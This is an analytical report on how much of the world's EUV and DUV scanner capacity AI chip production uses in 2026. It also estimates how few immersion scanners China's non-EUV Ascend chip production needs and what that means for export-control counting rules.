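For 2030, Patel expected about 700 EUV machines, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that capacity. ASML has since raised its production plans, so 700 may be too low. Patel also held the number of passes per gigawatt and the output per machine constant, but both are rising.

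### AI's share of EUV capacity in 2026

No chipmaker reports how much of its EUV capacity goes to AI, so the share has to come from separate estimates for 3 nm logic, 5 nm logic and memory.

**3 nm logic.** Chiam and colleagues expect AI, including CPUs and network chips for AI servers, to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. They don't state the total output in wafers, but they expect smartphones to use 437,000. Smartphones and other CPUs take most of the remaining 40%. If smartphones take 30% to 40% of the total, TSMC will make 1.1 to 1.5 million 3 nm wafers in the year. At the midpoint of 1.3 million, AI takes about 770,000.

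**5 nm logic.** Blackwell uses a version of TSMC's 5 nm process, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to outsell Rubin in 2026. They don't say how many wafers Blackwell will need. The assumption here is 400,000 AI wafers, with a range of 200,000 to 600,000, to cover Blackwell and some older accelerators.

**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up a much larger share of the world's DRAM wafers than of its DRAM bits. Chiam and colleagues describe a scenario in which a 25% cut in consumer device sales frees 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM, which they put at about 7% of total demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand. Total demand is therefore about 396,000 million gigabits, of which HBM accounts for about 35,000 million, or 9%.

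HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, so its 9% share of DRAM bits takes 23% to 28% of DRAM wafers. Harchandani's forecast implies about 22 million DRAM wafers in 2026, of which a quarter, or about 5.6 million, would go to HBM.

AI servers also contain ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's Grace CPU has 512 GB and serves two GPUs, or 256 GB per GPU. A Blackwell Ultra GPU also has 288 GB of HBM, which takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The ordinary DRAM therefore adds about 30%, or 1.7 million wafers, for a total of 7.3 million a year, or about 600,000 a month. Harchandani expected AI servers to need around 1 million wafers a month by 2030.

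The same figures provide a check on Patel's estimate of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt. HBM for 350,000 Rubin GPUs, at 288 GB each, would take about 130,000 wafers. The ordinary memory for Rubin's CPU, three times as much as Grace has, would add about 100,000. Patel's estimate falls between the 130,000 for HBM alone and the 230,000 total. If the total is right, a gigawatt needs about four EUV machines instead of three and a half.

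If all 7.3 million wafers needed Harchandani's five EUV passes, they would take up 64 machines. That is implausible, because the memory makers have only about 67 for DRAM, and almost none would be left for the ordinary DRAM made on the same processes. The current average is probably lower, partly because Micron adopted EUV late. At an average of three passes, the wafers would need 38 machines. That number will rise as memory makers move to newer processes, which use more EUV and immersion layers, as ASML told investors in July 2026 (StatementDog has the transcript).

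| AI wafers in 2026 | Wafers | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 770,000 | 20 | 15.4 million | 27 |
| 5 nm logic | 400,000 | 14 | 5.6 million | 10 |
| DRAM, including HBM | 7,300,000 | 3 | 21.9 million | 38 |
| Total | 8,470,000 | – | 42.9 million | 75 |

AI chips therefore take about 75 of the 300 machines, or a quarter. The share could be anywhere from 15% to 35%, because the wafer estimates and pass counts are uncertain. Patel's figures give a similar result. He expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, which would take about 70 machines at three and a half per gigawatt. That total leaves out capacity added in other countries, but it also includes some American capacity that will hold chips from earlier years or do other work.

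AI takes nearly 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers but just a quarter of the scanner time, because all of TSMC's 3 nm production needs only about 46 machines at Patel's rate. TSMC's other machines print 5 nm chips for phones and computers, start up the 2 nm process or do development work.

AI's share is rising quickly. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of 3 nm output in 2027. Even if TSMC made no more 3 nm wafers that year than in 2026, AI would take about 1.1 million wafers and need another 12 scanners.

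### DUV machines for the same wafers

According to Patel, a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks, 20 of them for EUV. That leaves about 50 passes for DUV machines. TSMC doesn't publish how it divides these among the types of DUV machine, but a plausible split is 28 immersion, 5 dry ArF, 14 KrF and 3 i-line passes. Immersion gets the most because it prints the finest patterns after EUV, and some of those layers need two exposures. The estimates below use the same split for 5 nm wafers.

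A DRAM wafer is assumed to need 15 immersion, 3 dry ArF, 13 KrF and 4 i-line passes. The immersion figure is at the low end of the 15 to 25 assumed for CXMT, which has no EUV machines. The assumed number of passes for any one scanner type could be wrong by half.

DUV machines run closer to their ratings than EUV machines do. Boom showed that the TWINSCAN NXT:870, a KrF machine rated at 330 wafers an hour, averaged more than 5,200 wafers a day over 13 weeks, about two-thirds of its rated maximum. It was available more than 95% of the time. The wider fleet is older and slower, so the table assumes 4,000 passes a day for immersion machines and 3,000 for the other DUV classes.

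Splitting the 5,500 DUV machines for 300 mm wafers into classes requires some guesswork about which older dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines to leave out.

| Class | Passes per gigawatt | Machines per gigawatt | Machines in the fleet | Gigawatts a year if they made nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 2.0 million | 3.5 | 300 | 86 |
| Immersion ArF | 4.3 million | 2.9 | 1,725 | 590 |
| Dry ArF | 0.8 million | 0.7 | 600 | 810 |
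| KrF | 3.1 million | 2.8 | 1,800 | 640 |
| i-line | 0.9 million | 0.8 | 1,375 | 1,750 |

A gigawatt of AI chips needs four and a half times as many DUV passes as EUV passes, but only about twice as many DUV machines as EUV machines. The EUV fleet could support about a seventh as much output as the immersion fleet. Even if every wafer needed twice as many immersion passes, the immersion fleet could still support almost 300 gigawatts.

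The immersion fleet may be slightly smaller than the table's central estimate of 1,550 machines. Boom put ASML's total at more than 1,300 in November 2024, and sales since then would bring that to at least 1,450 by the end of 2025. Having 100 fewer machines would lower the result by only about 35 gigawatts.

More importantly, older immersion machines can't print every immersion layer of a 3 nm chip, because some layers need the overlay accuracy of the newest models. But even if only 400 machines were accurate enough, and all 28 immersion passes on a logic wafer needed one of them, those machines could support more than 300 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

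Under the same assumptions, the AI wafers of 2026 require about 97 immersion, 25 dry ArF, 102 KrF and 30 i-line machines. Memory accounts for most of this work, including 77% of the immersion passes and 85% of the KrF passes, so an estimate based only on AI processors would miss most of the DUV machines that AI uses. These figures leave out flash memory for data centres, which would mainly add KrF and i-line passes.

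### Lithography for packaging

AI chips need further lithography after the processor and memory wafers are finished. In CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips, a scanner or stepper patterns the interposer under the processor and its HBM. HBM also needs lithography for the metal connections through each DRAM chip and the contacts on its surfaces. These patterns are coarse enough for i-line machines.

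Patterning the interposers for 2026's AI chips would take roughly 20 older lithography machines. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, the year's 1.17 million AI logic wafers would yield the equivalent of 7.5 million GPUs. If each interposer is as large as five ordinary exposure fields, about ten fit on a wafer, so these GPUs need about 750,000 interposer wafers. At ten passes per wafer, that is 7.5 million passes. The estimate assumes 1,000 passes a day per machine, which is slow because older machines have to join several exposures to cover one interposer.

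The contacts and through-chip connections add about 25 million passes, assuming four on each HBM wafer and two on each logic wafer. At 3,000 passes a day per machine, that takes another 23 machines, for a total of a little over 40. The pass counts are guesses, so the real total could easily be 20 or 100.

ASML's newer TWINSCAN XT:260 could reduce the number of machines needed for interposers. It shrinks the mask pattern by a factor of two instead of four, so each exposure covers four times the area. ASML claims up to four times the productivity of existing machines, which would cut the number from 20 to about five.

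Packaging lithography is therefore unlikely to limit AI chip output for long. Chiam and colleagues describe CoWoS capacity as tight but easing, and say TSMC plans it around the supply of 3 nm wafers. Packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor can take on some of the work, and some Google and Amazon chips use Intel's EMIB packaging instead. This makes packaging a poor place to count AI chips, since an inspector who watched only TSMC's packaging plants would miss some of the output.

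### Needed for AI and mostly used for AI

Making AI chips with today's methods requires every class of scanner but uses less than half of each class's capacity. About three-quarters of EUV capacity and well over 90% of immersion capacity goes to other chips or development, or is unused.

The importance of each scanner class to AI chip production depends on what could replace it. A chipmaker short of dry ArF or KrF scanners could use immersion scanners instead, at a higher cost. Replacing EUV means redesigning the chip or using immersion multi-patterning, which the next section covers.

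Some production lines, such as TSMC's 3 nm lines, are already used mostly for AI chips, even though the class of scanners as a whole is not. TSMC is moving some processing steps to other factories to get more 3 nm wafers out of the same space, so a scanner at a factory known for older chips may be printing layers of AI processors.

The machine counts below are equivalents. AI chips need about as much work as 100 immersion machines can do, but that work is spread over many more machines that also print other chips. The shares are of the fleet at the start of 2026, so machines added during the year would lower them slightly.

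| Class | Passes per 3 nm AI wafer | Passes per AI DRAM wafer | Machines tied up by AI in 2026 | Range | Share of the class's 300 mm fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 20 | 3 | 75 | 45–110 | 25% |
| Immersion ArF | 28 | 15 | 100 | 50–200 | 6% |
| Dry ArF | 5 | 3 | 25 | 10–60 | 4% |
| KrF | 14 | 13 | 100 | 50–200 | 6% |
| i-line, including packaging | 3, plus about 2 for packaging | 4, plus about 4 for packaging HBM | 75 | 35–150 | 5% |

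## AI chips made without EUV in China

China makes AI chips with immersion scanners alone, and it needs few of them. At the end of 2025, the advanced production lines of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had enough work to keep about 15 of the country's roughly 400 immersion scanners busy. Huawei's 2026 AI chip production needs three or four. Low yields and a memory shortage limit output more than the number of scanners does, although scanners could become the main limit if China expands as fast as it plans to.

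### Printing a 7 nm chip with immersion machines

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm technology. Huawei uses it for the Kirin 9030 phone chip. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes slicing through one of these chips and measuring how far apart the lines are in each layer.

The closer together a layer's lines are, the more multi-patterning it needs. An immersion machine resolves 38 nm, so in one exposure it can print lines as little as 76 nm apart, centre to centre. Doubling the lines with a deposited film (self-aligned double patterning) reduces this spacing to as little as 38 nm, and doing so twice (quadruple patterning) reduces it to as little as 19 nm. Both techniques start with a single exposure, but the factory needs more exposures to cut the lines where the circuit has gaps.

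| Layer on N+3 | Line spacing (nm) | Technique | Exposures (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins, the silicon ridges that form the transistors | 32 | Quadruple patterning | 3 |
| Transistor gates | 57 | Double patterning | 2 |
| Lowest wiring layer (M0) | 32.5 | Quadruple patterning | 4 |
| Next two wiring layers (M1 and M2) | 38 and 40 | Double patterning | 3 each |
| M3 | 44 | Double patterning | 2 or 3 |
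| M4 to M6 | 80 to 82 | Single exposure | 1 each |

Ahmad and Wagner measured the spacings, but the exposure counts are rough. An analysis on the industry forum SemiWiki gives four exposures for a critical wiring layer on N+2, the previous process, and suggests that four could also be enough on N+3, one for the lines and three for the cuts. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, Chen describes a SMIC patent application in which one layer could need five masks.

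TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV, fits about as many transistors into a square millimetre (108 million) as N+3 does (113 million). N6's finest wires are about 40 nm apart, so they don't need quadruple patterning.

A 7 nm process can take 34 patterning steps without EUV, compared with nine with it. The 34 steps presumably cover only the most intricate layers. Adding one pass each for M4 to M6 and for the vias that connect them brings the total to about 40 immersion passes per wafer. Tom's Hardware reports a narrower count of only the multi-patterning masks up to M2, with about 19 for SMIC's process and 10 for a TSMC process with EUV.

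Finer processes will need more patterning steps. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's next process, N+4, to match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. At that density, the M2 metal layer would need quadruple patterning, and the M1 layer probably would too. Chen, in *CSTIC 2023*, estimated that a 5 nm design without EUV would take about 80 masks for the multi-patterned layers alone.

### Defects and yield

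Every extra pass can ruin a chip. If each pass left 99% of chips unharmed, 91% would survive nine passes and 71% would survive 34. Actual losses depend on which steps go wrong, and estimates of SMIC's yield vary widely.

Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 0.14 defects (presumably per square centimetre) for SMIC's 7 nm process, around double the figure for TSMC's N5 and N6. Goldman Sachs is more pessimistic and expects SMIC's yield on advanced chips to be 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). The research group Epoch AI used a 70% yield as an example for a 137 mm² phone chip.

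These figures are comparable only for chips of the same size. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die (a single piece of silicon) in square centimetres, and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each, and about 143 of these dies fit on a wafer.

| Basis | Defects per cm² | Yield for a 400 mm² die | Good dies per wafer |
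|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's N5 and N6 | 0.07 | 76% | 108 |
| SMIC, according to SemiAnalysis | 0.14 | 57% | 82 |
| Epoch AI's example | 0.26 | 35% | 50 |
| SMIC, if Goldman Sachs's 23% is for dies this size | 0.37 | 23% | 33 |

The estimates of how many good dies SMIC gets from each wafer differ by a factor of 2.5. The calculations below use 50, which is near the middle.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because their dies are much larger than a phone chip's and yields would be too low. Huawei has partly avoided this problem by shrinking its dies. The earlier Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm². At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, only 14 of the 80 dies on a wafer would work. Switching to 400 mm² dies more than doubles the area of working silicon from each wafer. Epoch AI reports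 that one version of the Ascend 950 was already in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, so TechInsights was probably too pessimistic about whether Huawei could make such chips, though perhaps not about their cost.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC makes

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of the year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts China's total output at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month.

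Goldman Sachs's forecast implies an even lower number for 2025, about 9,000 wafers a month, because it has supply growing by 46% a year for ten years to reach 410,000 in 2035. The bank may be counting only working chips, converted into whole wafers. If so, its figure is compatible with SemiAnalysis's, because 23% of 45,000 is about 10,000. Nikkei's figure could also be lower than SemiAnalysis's because Nikkei describes output, while SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, and new production lines take time to fill.

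Estimates that cover only SMIC will miss a growing share of China's advanced chip production. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. Hua Hong could be making several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

### Ascend output and foreign dies

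Sources agree on Huawei's output for 2025 but not for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis projection of 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips. According to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, Bloomberg reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies that year, which would be enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each.

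Epoch AI's figure is more convincing because it is newer and comes from adding up the memory available for each model. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Half of Epoch AI's total is the Ascend 950PR, which avoids the shortage of HBM by using slower DRAM.

| Model | Chips in 2026 | Likely source of processor dies | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
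| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | SMIC | Ordinary Chinese DRAM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | TSMC stockpile and SMIC | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | SMIC | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | SMIC | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Huawei obtained the TSMC dies through an intermediary, Sophgo, despite export controls. SemiAnalysis put the stockpile at 2.9 million dies. The Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 2.4 million, assuming that 610,000 of them were 910Cs, that the others had one die each and that a fifth of all chips failed during packaging. The stockpile could therefore have supplied all of them. SMIC was making Ascend dies too, so TSMC probably didn't supply every die, but its share was likely well over half.

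The foreign share is lower for 2026. If all Ascends made in the previous two years used TSMC dies, about 500,000 of those dies would remain, enough for 13% of the dies in 2026 Ascends. If SMIC made enough of the earlier dies that TSMC dies remained for all 430,000 of the 910Cs, the share would be 29%. About a third of the 2026 chips use foreign HBM.

### How many scanners this takes

SemiAnalysis's 45,000 wafers a month makes a good starting point, because the figures from Nikkei and Goldman Sachs are much lower and would require fewer machines:

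1. 45,000 wafers a month is 1,500 a day.
2. At 40 immersion passes each, they need 60,000 passes a day.
3. A machine that completes 4,000 passes a day, the rate assumed for immersion machines elsewhere, does one-fifteenth of that. SMIC therefore needs 15 machines.

SemiAnalysis called its estimate of 45,000 conservative. In a separate 2025 article, it put SMIC's capacity for that year at nearly 50,000 wafers a month, which would take about 17 machines.

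| Case | Wafers a month | Immersion passes per wafer | Passes per machine per day | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei's upper limit | 20,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 7 |
| SemiAnalysis, end of 2025 | 45,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 15 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | 60,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 20 |
| Twice the passes on slow machines | 45,000 | 80 | 2,400 | 50 |

The slow rate of 2,400 passes a day equals 100 wafers an hour, which Raaijmakers considers necessary for a commercially viable immersion machine. Even at that rate, SMIC would need only 50 of the roughly 90 immersion machines it probably owns. A real factory needs some spare machines and reserves others for particular layers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Most of SMIC's immersion machines must be printing older kinds of chips or partly idle.

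The Ascend 950 needs far fewer scanners. Huawei's 1.07 million chips need about 2.7 million dies, allowing for packaging failures. At 50 good dies per wafer, that is 54,000 wafers for the year, or the work of one and a half scanners. Even with 80 passes per wafer, slow scanners and a yield of 23%, seven or eight would be enough.

Making the Chinese memory for these chips takes about two more machines. Epoch AI's figures for CXMT's output imply that the HBM for 240,000 chips uses roughly 90,000 wafers, and the ordinary DRAM for the 950PR might use another 50,000. The two-machine estimate assumes 20 immersion passes per memory wafer, the middle of the range for CXMT.

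#### What 50 more machines could add

Fifty more immersion machines could print the processors and HBM for nearly 8 million Ascend 950DTs a year if nothing else limited output:

1. At 4,000 passes a day each, the machines complete 73 million passes a year.
2. The processor dies for one chip use a twentieth of a wafer, which takes 2 passes.
3. Its HBM uses three-eighths of a wafer, which takes 7.5 passes.
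4. 73 million divided by 9.5 is about 7.7 million chips.

That is five times the number of Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A 950DT has roughly half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, so the total equals about 3.9 million H100s. Nvidia's output in 2026 will equal about 23 million H100s. China bought about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, so acquiring 50 took less than seven months.

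The HBM takes up most of the scanner time because CXMT is new to making it and much of its output is defective. Better yields would raise the number of chips, and replacing the HBM with ordinary DRAM, as in the 950PR, would raise it to more than 20 million.

### What limits output instead

The clearest shortage in 2026 is of HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), the price of the 950DT rose 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, raised the price of its next chip 20–30%.

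CXMT's HBM production should grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses. Producing 100,000 a month would occupy only about 17 immersion machines. Goldman Sachs expects CXMT to meet 40% of China's HBM demand by 2028. But CXMT may use some of its wafers for ordinary DRAM instead, because high DRAM prices let it make good money without the difficult work of stacking chips into HBM. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times as high as a year earlier, partly because of those prices.

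SMIC's wafers are scarce too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. But a shortage of wafers does not necessarily mean a shortage of scanners, because raising the yield from 23% to 50% would more than double the number of working chips from the same machines.

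Making these chips also requires other equipment and materials. Each scanner needs a matching track, the machine that coats the wafer with resist and develops it. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the track market in 2022, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist. Chinese toolmakers are stronger in deposition and etching, which multi-patterning requires more of. Tom's Hardware reports that they supply more than 40% of the etching and thin-film equipment that Chinese factories buy, compared with 18% of the lithography equipment.

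### Do scanners cap China's AI chips?

The AI Futures Project calls restrictions on lithography machines "a crucial bottleneck for China's AI chip efforts", because China can expand 7 nm production only with imported machines until its own are good enough. Tom's Hardware says lithography rather than factory space limits CXMT's expansion. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI see HBM as a bigger constraint, and SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production.

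The second view is much better supported for 2026, because Ascend chips use about 1% of China's immersion machines. The first view is stronger for the years ahead, because Nikkei's sources describe a target of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm within one to two years, and some mention another 500,000 by 2030.

| Production goal | Wafers a month | Immersion passes per wafer | Machines needed |
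|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic in one to two years | 100,000 | 40 | 33 |
| Advanced logic in 2030 | 600,000 | 40 | 200 |
| Advanced logic in 2030, at 5 nm | 600,000 | 80 | 400 |
| CXMT's memory after its new factories open | 600,000 | 20 | 100 |

At 80 passes per wafer, the 2030 target for logic alone would require as many immersion machines as China has today. At 40 passes, it would require 185 more than SMIC's advanced lines used at the end of 2025. At the pace of early 2026, buying that many would take four years and leave none for CXMT, which would need about 40 more. China could move machines from making older chips, but it couldn't easily meet both goals without large imports. The 2030 target may be unrealistic for other reasons, since it is far above Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2035.

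Export rules that target SMIC's 7 nm factories can also leave them short of machines even when China has plenty overall. The proposed MATCH Act would affect China's whole immersion fleet by ending ASML's servicing. If worn parts halved each machine's output, SMIC would need 30 machines instead of 15 to maintain its current advanced production, which it could still manage. But if the fleet kept deteriorating without replacements, it would eventually limit output.

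### Counting rules that cover only EUV

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 AI chip output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. A count based only on EUV machines would include none of China's advanced AI chips. That undercount is small for now, but it could grow several times over even if no EUV machines enter China.

The rule would also miss some chips made elsewhere. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 with immersion machines, so the 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from it probably didn't need EUV either. A count of scanners by country would also miss that these dies went to Huawei, because it measures only where factories can print chips.

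Adding immersion machines to the rule would cover this production but set a very loose limit. China's 400 immersion machines could print about 60 million Ascend 950DTs a year if they did nothing else, 40 times the number of Ascends expected in 2026. Inspectors would need to know how many wafers SMIC and Hua Hong start on their 7 nm lines and how many of the resulting chips work. Tracking HBM production would be a useful second check because few companies make HBM, but it would not have counted the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which don't use HBM.
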